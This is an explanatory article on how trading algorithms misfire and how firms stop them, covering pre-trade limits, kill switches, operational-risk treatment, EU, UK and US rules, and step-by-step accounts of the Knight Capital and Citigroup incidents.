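# Stopping trading algorithms that go wrong: human override, kill switches and operational risk models

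## How automated trading works and where it can be stopped

Automated trading is the use of software to choose, place or manage orders in financial markets. Banks, brokers and specialist trading firms use it to deal in shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception. (ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, coordinates the EU's national market regulators.)

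A *misfire* occurs when trading software sends orders that nobody at the firm intended, because of a fault in the code, data or settings, or a typing error. In 2012, a misfire cost Knight Capital, an American broker, several hundred million dollars in under an hour. Misfires can also move prices for everyone else in the market.

Firms guard against faulty algorithms with automatic limits and staff who watch live trading. They also keep a *kill switch* in reserve, which cancels a firm's unexecuted orders at once and, in most designs, blocks new ones. The loss from a malfunction depends heavily on the *time to stop*, which runs from the first wrong order until the firm blocks or cancels the last one. Firms record any money lost as an operational loss, and these records help them and their regulators judge how much capital to hold against future losses.

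### The path of an order

A small trading firm wants to buy 500,000 shares at about £4 each, for a total of about £2 million. The figures are invented, but the order takes a common route to the market.

Automated trading begins with a signal, a calculation which suggests that shares are worth buying. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), commonly called RTS 6, distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which work out how to carry out a decision already made. Many firms use only execution algorithms and leave the choice to a person, who can stop the process by declining to act. Other firms have no such person. ESMA notes that some firms now produce signals with machine learning, including generative AI, and feed them into conventional trading software, often with no human step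 in between.

The next stage is the *parent order*, the whole quantity to be traded, which a trader types in or the software generates. Nothing has reached the market yet, so this is the cheapest place to catch a mistake. The firm can run its first *pre-trade controls* here, which are automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches a trading venue. The trader can override a *soft block*, which is a warning or temporary stop, but not a *hard block*.

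A single order for half a million shares would probably move the price against the buyer. An execution algorithm therefore splits this parent order into *child orders*, say 1,000 orders of 500 shares, and releases them over the day. One common method, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), spreads the child orders in line with the market's usual trading volume. The trader can pause the algorithm while it runs or cancel whatever remains, and so can the firm's risk function if the firm has given it that power. The trading business is the *first line* of defence, and the independent risk function that checks it is the *second line*. ESMA does not accept the head of a trading desk as independent of the traders on that desk.

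Slicing can let an oversized order pass a limit that applies only to individual orders. If the trader types 5,000,000 shares by mistake, each child order is still 500 shares, worth £2,000, so all 10,000 of them pass a cap of £50,000 per order. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order, to each child order, and to the running total of the child orders.

A *router* then picks the exchange or other venue for each child order, and a *gateway* sends it. The gateway is the program that connects the firm to the outside and converts each order into the message format the recipient accepts. Every order on that connection passes through the gateway, whichever desk or algorithm produced it, so it is a natural place for firm-wide limits and the kill switch. It is also the last point the firm controls. Staff need to know where orders came from to cancel only the bad ones, so the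 European Commission expects a firm to be able to trace every order to an algorithm, a trader or a client at all times.

The small firm in the example is probably not a member of the exchange, so it trades through a broker that is. EU law calls this arrangement *direct electronic access*. The client's orders either pass through the broker's own systems (direct market access) or go straight to the venue under the broker's trading code (sponsored access). The broker is responsible for them in both cases. ESMA holds that the broker must run its own pre-trade controls, separate from the client's, and that only the broker may set or change their parameters. If the client is not an EU-regulated investment firm, the broker alone is responsible to the regulator. The broker therefore has both the power to block the client's orders and a strong reason to use it.

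At the venue, a matching engine pairs buy orders with sell orders. The venue can reject an order, cancel a member's resting orders or halt trading in a share, and a sister regulation to RTS 6, known as RTS 7, obliges EU venues to keep controls of this sort. In the UK, the FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) include effective mechanisms at venues to manage volatility and monitor members' activity. (The FCA, the Financial Conduct Authority, is the UK's markets regulator.)

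An order can be cancelled until the exchange matches it with another party's order. Matching creates a trade, and although exchanges have rules for annulling obvious errors, the firm cannot count on them. A kill switch does not undo completed trades, so the firm has to *flatten*, which means trading out of the remaining positions at whatever prices the market then offers.

The last stage is clearing, where a clearing house steps between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade to both. Only its members deal with it directly, and a member that clears for other firms is liable for their trades. The member can cap a client's positions or refuse to take on more, and a separate chapter of RTS 6 covers the controls it must have. Because it usually acts on positions that already exist, it can keep a misfire from growing but can rarely prevent one.

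### What counts as algorithmic trading

The legal definition of algorithmic trading determines which firms must have these controls. In the EU, it comes from the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which took effect in January 2018. It covers trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines at least one order parameter, with limited or no human intervention. The parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. Systems that only route orders, confirm them or process finished trades are exempt, but a "smart" router that also sets, for example, the size of each piece of an order is covered. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is also exempt, provided the execution is not algorithmic.

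Many firms have a trader authorise orders, one by one or in batches, before they are sent. According to ESMA's 2026 briefing, this is still algorithmic trading if an algorithm chose the price or the quantity. On ESMA's reading, human involvement takes a system out of the definition only when a person determines every trading parameter.

The directive's wording gives the firms some support. If approving every order is still only "limited" human intervention, it is hard to say what the phrase adds. ESMA argues that the danger comes from a bad parameter, which approving the order afterwards does not correct. That seems right in practice. A person who approves hundreds of orders an hour cannot examine each of them, and in the fastest markets nobody tries. In *Renaissance at market speed*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), told an audience of traders that a human cannot approve every decision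 at market speed.

The briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it do not have to explain why. But ESMA encourages national regulators to use it when they authorise and inspect firms, so a firm that relies on the approval argument should expect a challenge. Staying outside the definition gives a firm little extra freedom, because ESMA expects even firms that trade entirely by hand to have controls against erroneous orders under the general rules on organisation and risk management.

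### Where misfires come from

Faulty code is the most obvious cause of failure. A program can be wrong from the day it goes live, or become harmful later when its environment changes. Old code is a particular hazard because people don't test code they think is no longer running. Knight's faulty trading began when a software release reactivated a long-unused function.

Wrong input is a human error that the software then carries out. Traders call it a "fat finger" error, such as an extra zero or a quantity typed into the field for value. In 2022, a Citigroup trader made such an error and sold $1.4 billion of European shares. According to Rathi, the FCA fined the bank £27.7 million.

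Stale data can make an algorithm go wrong even when its code and settings are correct. If a price feed freezes at 100 while the market falls to 95, an algorithm that quotes prices to other traders will keep offering to buy at 99.9, and traders who notice will sell to it. Each order looks reasonable compared with the last price the firm received. ESMA lists warnings about old data feeds among the controls a firm may need.

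Wrong settings are harder to spot. Someone may loosen a threshold or run an algorithm in a market it wasn't tuned for. ESMA is concerned that a firm could recalibrate an algorithm in small steps, none big enough to trigger a new test, until it behaves quite differently from the version that last passed testing.

In a runaway loop, an algorithm keeps sending orders because it never registers that the job is done. For example, it may buy repeatedly if the message reporting a completed purchase is lost. To stop this, the system can keep a running total of child orders, which should never exceed the parent order, and a throttle can halt a strategy after a set number of repeated executions.

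Misfires often have more than one origin. Knight's had at least two, since the revived code also kept no proper count of what it had already bought and sold. The origin matters because it determines which safeguards still work. A *price collar*, which rejects orders priced too far from a reference price, protects well against a mistyped price. But if the reference price comes from the same frozen feed the algorithm is using, the collar passes the bad orders. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several safeguards together.

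In November 2026 the FCA warned wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures had led to undetected gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

### Why a misfire is an operational risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank regulators agree on capital standards, defines *operational risk* as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition covers legal risk, including regulators' fines, but not strategic or reputational risk.

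A misfire counts as operational risk, although its losses can look like market risk. In the earlier example, the trader who typed 5,000,000 instead of 500,000 left the firm with 4.5 million unwanted shares, worth £18 million, at the end of the day. The firm sold them 2% lower and lost £360,000. The loss came from a fall in price, but it is operational because the firm held the shares only through a person's error and a control that failed to catch it. If the firm had bought the shares on purpose, the same £360,000 would have been a market loss. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a model that runs exactly as designed but on an assumption that was foolish from the start.

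EU rules oblige firms to manage the risks that arise from their activities, processes and systems, and ESMA counts sending erroneous orders among those risks. Misfires are only one kind of operational risk. According to the FCA, UK wholesale firms reported 170 operational incidents in 2025, and failures at outside suppliers were the root cause of 26%. That count covers incidents of every kind, so it doesn't show how often misfires occur.

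### The rules and whom they bind

Five sets of rules come up repeatedly in this field.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 17, with RTS 6 (EU) | Investment firms and banks that trade algorithmically; brokers that give direct electronic access; general clearing members | Applies since January 2018; non-binding ESMA guidance added in February 2026 |
| UK version of RTS 6 | The same kinds of firm in the UK | Kept after Brexit; in force, with a minor amendment proposed in 2026 |
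| SS5/18, Prudential Regulation Authority (UK) | Banks and large investment firms under the Authority's supervision that trade algorithmically | Issued in 2018; a statement of what supervisors expect |
| Rule 15c3-5, Securities and Exchange Commission (US) | Broker-dealers with access to an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that lend that access to clients | Adopted in 2010 |
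| Electronic trading risk principles, Commodity Futures Trading Commission (US) | Futures exchanges, which must in turn impose controls on their participants | Adopted in 2020 |

These rules apply at different points on an order's path. EU law focuses mainly on the firm that runs the algorithm, but also places duties on brokers, clearing members and venues. The US share-trading rule places the duty on the broker at the gateway, so a trading firm that is not itself a broker-dealer is affected by the rule through its broker's limits. The US principles for futures start with the exchange.

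The UK has been moving inherited EU financial law into its regulators' own rulebooks, and in 2023 Parliament gave the authorities power to modify RTS 6. The regulation was still in force in late 2026. An FCA consultation that closed in November would delete short-selling flags from RTS 6's record-keeping requirements, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions for the New UK Transaction Reporting Regime*. This change would not affect trading controls. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* lists a plan, put out for consultation in July, to move the venue standard, RTS 7, into the FCA's rulebook and revoke RTS 8, but it does not list RTS 6. The FCA has said that it wants fewer prescriptive checks in wholesale markets generally, so a fuller rewrite of RTS 6 would not be a great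 surprise.

In the meantime the FCA is enforcing its existing rules. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) assessed a sample of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, against RTS 6. According to Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading controls*, the review also drew on SS5/18, and so held these firms to standards close to those for banks. Many of the firms understood their obligations reasonably well, but how thoroughly and rigorously they had implemented them varied widely.

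No regulator has the staff to inspect every algorithm, so RTS 6 relies on firms' own managers and control functions. *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* develops this point from interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021. Most of their firms had made an honest effort to comply. The dangers they described were fatigue, complacency, cost pressure, overreliance on outside expertise, and limits set so generously that they seldom stop anything. The interviewees came from the author's professional network, which probably favours firms that take the rules seriously, so the industry as a whole may be doing somewhat worse.

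## Two misfires traced step by step: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Regulators have published enough detail on two misfires to show what each safeguard did and when. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, published its findings on Knight in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In the UK, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large banks and investment firms, investigated Citigroup in parallel. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the day of the misfire, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the four years leading up to it.

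Both firms settled, Knight without admitting or denying the findings and Citigroup without disputing them, so no court has tested the regulators' accounts. The times and amounts are probably accurate, since trading systems log them automatically. The regulators' views on what would have prevented each misfire are judgements, and some are better supported than others.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

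Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, took parent orders from the rest of the firm, split them into child orders and sent those to exchanges and other venues. In the summer of 2012 Knight was changing SMARS so that its customers could use the Retail Liquidity Program, a service for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange planned to open on 1 August.

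The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, but this did no harm for seven years because no order activated the function.

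Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the old code was gone from every server. SMARS ran on eight servers, and from 27 July Knight's technicians copied the new code to a few at a time. One technician missed the eighth, and nobody noticed.

The table follows the safeguards from that release to the end of the misfire, in New York time.

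| Time | Safeguard | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | Second technician's check of the release | Knight did not require one |
| 1 August, from 8:01 | Automated error emails | Knight's system sent 97 before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| 9:30 | Price cap on each parent order | Did not apply to orders that Knight received before the opening for the opening auction |
| From 9:30 | $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares | The account went past the limit, and the orders continued |
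| From 9:30 | PMON, the firm's main risk monitor | Showed senior staff a large position but could not stop orders |
| Between 9:30 and about 10:15 | Repair by the technology team | Spread the fault to the other seven servers |

Orders intended for trading before the official opening triggered the emails an hour and a half before the losses began. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not review them. According to the SEC, monitoring these emails could have prevented the misfire. That is plausible, although a reader would still have had to recognise the name of a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. A second check of the eight servers looks like the surer remedy because it would not have required anyone to interpret an error message.

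When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously, regardless of the trades already done. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but Knight had not linked that information to SMARS. Knight ran most of its checks for erroneous orders before the orders reached SMARS, and the 212 parent orders involved were normal at that point. It had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

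The price cap kept an order within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. It did not cover these orders, and it would probably have helped only a little if it had, because it would not have taken effect until a share's price had moved that far.

Shares that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. If they grew at a steady pace, the account broke its limit within the first second. The limit would have made a good trigger for an automatic stop, but Knight had not connected it to one. One trading group elsewhere in the firm did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that breached their profit-and-loss limits.

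PMON reported positions only after the trades had happened. It produced no automatic alerts, so it relied entirely on people watching it. It did not display limits, so viewers had to remember the limit on the 33 Account to see that the firm had broken it. During busy periods, PMON ran late and gave wrong figures. Senior staff noticed the position building up at the opening, but the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from.

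Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, so the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, a natural guess because that code was the latest change. But orders were still arriving with the flag set, and without the new code they activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC did not record what finally stopped the orders.

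In about 45 minutes, the 212 parent orders produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order, for a total of more than 397 million shares. (The SEC's (2013) press release gives the figure as 4 million orders, but the formal findings count executions and mention only "millions" of orders.) Knight was left with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

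Part of that loss came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Knight's trading gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones. The loss left Knight short of regulatory capital. In July 2013, its parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, to form KCG Holdings.

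Knight had already had a smaller misfire. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery test. On Monday morning, a desk that quotes buying and selling prices was still using that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding the test data to a checklist. These changes made the same accident less likely, but Knight did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause, an ability it needed ten months later.

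Knight's compliance reviews had the same weakness. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied since July 2011, and Knight's staff concluded that the firm met it. Their assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, so it could not reveal missing ones. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Until July 2012, Knight's written description of its controls left out the desk behind the October loss. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate the rule requires, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

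The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the trading loss, censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first under the market access rule. The SEC also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules by selling shares without marking the orders as short sales or arranging to borrow the stock.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

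On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup's London trading company to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World, a global share index. Taking the other side of that trade would expose the bank to a fall in the index. A trader on the Delta 1 desk, which deals in products that closely track the price of shares, planned to reduce the exposure by selling European shares, starting with a $58 million sale.

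The spreadsheet tool that would have broken the index down into its shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order system, PTE. PTE had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a $444 billion basket of sell orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

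The trader did check the amount. The field they looked at multiplies the number of units by the index price at the previous day's close, but the data feed that supplied the price was down, and PTE used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56, PTE displayed a pop-up box with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without reading all the warnings. PTE then cancelled only the orders that had hit a hard block.

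One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Its message should have shown this basket's value, but PTE could not calculate that without market data, so it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("Wave notional" is the bank's term for a basket's total value). The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this message. The missing index price seems to have spoiled both the figure the trader relied on and the warning meant to catch the mistake, a common-cause failure.

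A second pop-up then showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Bad design explains this step less easily, because the figure on the screen was more than 3,000 times the intended one. Habit may be part of the explanation, since a trader on the desk had said after a minor incident in November 2020 that pop-ups about market data and price limits appeared frequently.

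The orders then went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, where a VWAP algorithm was to trade them over the rest of the day. The table shows how much of the basket was left after each safeguard. Times are in London time, and the amounts are the FCA's figures, which do not quite add up in the last steps.

| Time | Safeguard | What it did | Still able to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:56 | Hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion | $196 billion |
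| 08:56 | Soft blocks and final confirmation | The trader overrode the first and accepted the second | $196 billion |
| 08:56 | Checks on entry to CitiSmart | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion | $189 billion |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | Alerts for orders above $25 million | Produced 284 alerts, which nobody escalated | $189 billion |
| 08:56:40 to 09:10:30 | Four automatic controls in CitiSmart | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
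| 09:10:30 | Cancellation by the trader | Ended the misfire, with $1.4 billion sold | Nothing |
| 09:31 | Email from a second monitoring team | Came 20 minutes after the cancellation | Nothing |

Automatic checks dealt with about 94% of the basket's value, but that figure somewhat overstates how well they worked. The FCA (2024), in announcing the fine, credited the bank's controls with blocking $255 billion. This total includes the seven orders that CitiSmart rejected because of missing data and holiday market closures. On another day, some of those orders might have gone through.

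The four controls in CitiSmart suspended orders only after they had begun to trade, and by the end 283 of the 284 orders had sold some shares. In its *Summary of the decision SaKo VI/2023 of November 9th, 2023* (2023), SIX Exchange Regulation, the Swiss exchange's enforcement arm, made it a central criticism that most of the controls worked only after a large number of orders had already traded. The decision does not name the firm, but the Insurance Journal (2025) identified it as Citigroup.

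The VWAP algorithm was designed to get a good price, but it also did much to limit the damage. It was spreading the sales over the whole day, so it had sent only a small part of each order to the market by the time the trader stepped in. An algorithm built for speed could have sold far more in the same 14 minutes.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the bank's New York Delta 1 desk had had one since May 2013. Both UK regulators call this block the primary control against such an error, and the FCA states that it would have cancelled the entire basket. That seems beyond doubt, since the New York limit was $4 billion and the basket was more than 100 times larger. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup applied one to orders sent straight to the market, but not to orders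 sent through CitiSmart. Some of the existing limits were too loose, including one that the bank had relaxed at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed.

The next safeguard was the staff who watched live orders. The team that normally monitored the bank's own desks had been one person short for a year, and its remaining staff were on scheduled leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the basket went out, it handed over to the Electronic Execution desk, which mainly monitored outside clients' orders. The 284 alerts appeared on the monitoring screen within six seconds. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the display showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not escalate them. As share prices fell, it answered clients' questions about the drop, rang other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. It learned from a senior manager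 that Citigroup was involved, after the trader had cancelled the basket.

A second team, E-Trading Risk & Controls, monitored all the bank's markets for signs of disorderly trading. Its system filtered out most of the alerts from the basket, so the team saw only eight. It emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The two UK notices describe the filtered alerts differently, and neither is consistent. The FCA's main narrative refers to "information alerts", its term for notices of large incoming orders, but its list of failings refers to suspension alerts, which report that a control has halted an order. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that 226 of 234 suspension alerts were filtered out, but its chronology also uses the phrase "information alerts". The figures fit suspension alerts better, because filtering out 226 of 234 leaves eight, whereas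 leaving eight of the 284 information alerts would have meant filtering out 276. The difference matters a little, since a run of suspensions is a stronger sign of trouble than a list of large orders.

The trader found the mistake by accident. At 09:07 they opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They expected a long position of about $1.075 billion but saw a short position of $800 million, mostly in European shares and growing rapidly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

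Stopping the orders therefore took just under 14 minutes from 08:56:40, when they began to trade. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives a figure of about 15 minutes because it counts from when the trader entered the order. It took about ten minutes for anyone to notice the problem and another three and a half to stop it. Neither regulator explains why the trader needed several attempts.

By then, an index of European shares outside the UK had already fallen just over 4%, within five minutes of the first orders. Finland's index fell about 7% and Sweden's about 8%, according to the exchange decision reproduced in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Prices recovered after about seven minutes. On the Swiss exchange, the price swings triggered automatic trading halts in several stocks.

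Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges identified Citigroup as the largest seller from their own data and tried to call the bank's registered head of trading, who no longer held the job. They needed several calls and messages to reach somebody in charge, and learned the reason for the misfire only at 10:09 London time, about an hour after the cancellation. Citigroup applied to have trades annulled at 13:08. An out-of-date contact list weakens the safeguards because an exchange that wants a member to stop trading needs someone to call, although Citigroup argued that one wrong entry out of five did not merit a sanction.

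The misfire cost the bank $48 million. The two UK fines came to £61.6 million in total, after a 30% discount for settling early. Regulators and exchanges in other countries added penalties of their own:

| Authority | Fine |
|---|---|
| FCA (UK) | £27,766,200 |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (UK) | £33,880,000 |
| BaFin (Germany) | €12,975,000 |
| SIX Swiss Exchange | 500,000 Swiss francs |
| Nasdaq Stockholm | 6 million kronor |
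| Nasdaq Helsinki | €350,000 |

BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined a separate company, Citigroup's German unit. That unit had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to the London company but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024).

The UK fines depended mainly on revenue. The FCA began with the £480.8 million that the London desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, the month New York got its basket limit. It took 15% of that to reflect the seriousness of the failings, deducted 45% from the result, in part for the bank's repairs and cooperation, and then applied the settlement discount. The bank's own $48 million loss had little effect, though the FCA listed it among the factors that pointed to a less serious breach.

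The Prudential Regulation Authority was harsher because the bank had received so many warnings. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE, and that erroneous orders might disrupt the market as a result. That month, the regulator wrote to several firms, including Citigroup, about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. In November 2021, it told the bank that its controls still fell short. Citigroup was working on these problems during this period, and according to the regulator it had fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had found, but it had not addressed the basket limit in London. According to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the regulator, this was the first enforcement action under the regulator's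 algorithmic trading rules.

### What the two cases share and where they differ

Each firm already had, in another part of its business, the kind of control that could have limited or prevented its misfire. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, and Citigroup had a basket limit in New York. But neither firm had anyone trace an order from beginning to end to find which protections were missing. Knight's reviewers worked from a list of existing controls, and Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time.

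Both firms also had early evidence of the problem. The 97 emails at Knight and the 284 alerts at Citigroup identified its source fairly precisely, but the people who received them did not think it was their job to act on them. At both firms, staff who saw the effects lost minutes looking for the cause.

The two cases differ mainly in how much the automatic controls did. Knight had no control that would cut off the router and no procedure telling staff when to do it themselves, so the misfire continued while people tried to understand it. At Citigroup, hard blocks and suspensions automatically removed most of an absurdly large basket, but the people watching the screens missed the rest. The basket limit would have prevented the misfire regardless of monitoring. Better monitoring could only have shortened it, because the first orders were already trading when the alerts appeared.

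The trader at Citigroup was also looking at their own position and knew what it should be. Once they saw the wrong figure, they could find the basket and cancel it without stopping anything else. Nobody at Knight had placed the runaway child orders, and the unwanted shares were in an account that mixed positions from several sources. To stop the misfire quickly, Knight would have had to disconnect the whole router, which would also have stopped the customer orders that the seven good servers were handling correctly. Staff will hesitate to do that unless the firm has decided in advance who may do it and when.

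## Setting limits that act before anyone can react

Staff at both Citigroup and Knight took many minutes to stop their erroneous orders. A pre-trade control can check an order in far less than a second without relying on anyone to notice a problem, but it depends on someone having chosen the right thing to limit and a sensible level. Knight's $2 million account limit was low enough but blocked nothing. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock blocked orders but was far too high.

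### The five controls in RTS 6

Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 obliges firms to run five kinds of pre-trade control on their algorithmic orders.

| Control | What it does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders priced too far from a reference price | A mistyped price | The wrong quantity at the right price; any price error if the reference price is stale |
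| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth more than a set sum | An extra zero in the quantity | A stream of small orders |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for more than a set number of shares or contracts | Oversized orders in cheap shares, or when no price is available | A stream of small orders |
| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations | An algorithm that floods a venue with messages | One huge order; a slow stream of bad ones |
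| Repeated execution throttle | Switches the trading system off after a set number of repeats | A runaway loop | A single large mistake |

A volume limit can stop orders that a value limit misses. A value limit needs a price, so if the price feed fails, the software cannot work out what an order is worth, as happened with one of Citigroup's warnings. A limit on the number of shares still works. It is also more useful for very cheap shares. An order for ten million shares at 2p each costs only £200,000, so it would pass a value limit of £250,000 even if it were several days' normal trading.

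Price collars have to check each order against an earlier price as well as the latest one, because an algorithm can move the price itself. Suppose an algorithm buys ten times within ten minutes, and each purchase raises the price by 0.5%. With a collar of 1% around the latest price, every order passes, yet the price ends up about 5% higher. A collar that also compared each order with the price ten minutes earlier would block the later orders.

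The throttle goes further than the other four because it stops the trading system as well as the order. Once the algorithm reaches its limit on repeated trades, the system must stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The limit is hard to set because some strategies legitimately repeat the same small trade thousands of times a day.

According to ESMA, these duties cover every order a firm sends to a trading venue, however small, including market makers' buy and sell quotes. A firm should not rely on the exchange's controls in place of its own. It may omit one of the five controls if that control makes no sense for the instrument or another already does the same thing, but ESMA expects it to justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

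### A stream of small orders

Suppose a faulty algorithm sends ten orders a second, each worth $50,000 and priced close to the market. Each order is modest, but together they total $500,000 a second, or $30 million a minute. The table shows what various limits would do. Their levels are invented, but plausible for a mid-sized trading desk.

| Limit | Time to stop | Value sent by then |
|---|---|---|
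| $100,000 per order | Never triggers | No bound |
| 100 messages per second | Never triggers | No bound |
| Running total of child orders, for a $2 million parent order | 4 seconds | $2 million |
| Throttle after 200 repeated executions | 20 seconds | $10 million |
| $25 million exposure limit for the desk | 50 seconds | $25 million |
| No automatic limit; a person notices after ten minutes | 10 minutes or more | At least $300 million |

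The running total stops the algorithm soonest, and ESMA wants one alongside the limits on parent and child orders to catch such loops. But it helps only if all the orders belong to the same parent. If the fault is in the software that produces the trading signals, it may create a new parent order every time, each complete and within its limits, so the firm needs a limit on the total across parents.

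The US rule for share trading, Rule 15c3-5, puts this kind of limit first. In the notice that adopted it, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the SEC required brokers to limit their financial exposure systematically and to block orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". Credit thresholds limit the exposure a customer can build up through the broker, and capital thresholds limit the broker's own trading. The rule's text, as published by LegalFix, applies the thresholds "in the aggregate", so a broker has to add a customer's orders together instead of judging them one at a time. According to a summary on Mondaq, brokers must also block erroneous orders and should set finer thresholds by sector or security where appropriate.

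RTS 6 similarly requires firms to set market and credit risk limits that reflect their capital, strategies and experience. Their systems must automatically block orders that would threaten the firm's own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, the controls should cover each client, instrument, trader and desk as well as the whole firm.

Neither rule specifies an amount. According to a second article on Mondaq, guidance issued by the SEC's staff in 2014 left the level of the thresholds to the broker's "reasonable business judgment". Some discretion is hard to avoid because firms differ so much in size, but it allows thresholds that protect very little. The SEC's staff describe the danger as brokers jeopardising their own finances, other firms and market stability. A threshold chosen with that danger in mind may be close to the largest loss or position the firm could survive, so a misfire can lose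 a great deal of money without reaching it.

The sum of the smaller limits matters too. If a firm has 40 desks and gives each a limit of $50 million, they can together build up $2 billion without any desk exceeding its limit. In *Market Access Controls*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, commends firms whose detailed limits add up to a reasonable total, or that combine limit usage across accounts and systems before each order goes out.

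The threshold also has to apply to the right quantity. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in gross exposure, which adds long and short positions together, but only about $350 million in net exposure, which subtracts short positions from long ones. RTS 6 requires firms to include an order in these calculations immediately after sending it, without waiting for it to trade. If the count runs two seconds late, the algorithm in the example overshoots its limit by $1 million.

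### One basket, hundreds of orders

Limits on single orders fail in much the same way when one instruction creates hundreds of orders at once. Citigroup's hard block of $2 billion per stock would have let a basket of 349 stocks reach $698 billion, more than the $444 billion the trader entered by mistake. The 291 erroneous orders that passed the hard blocks averaged about $670 million each.

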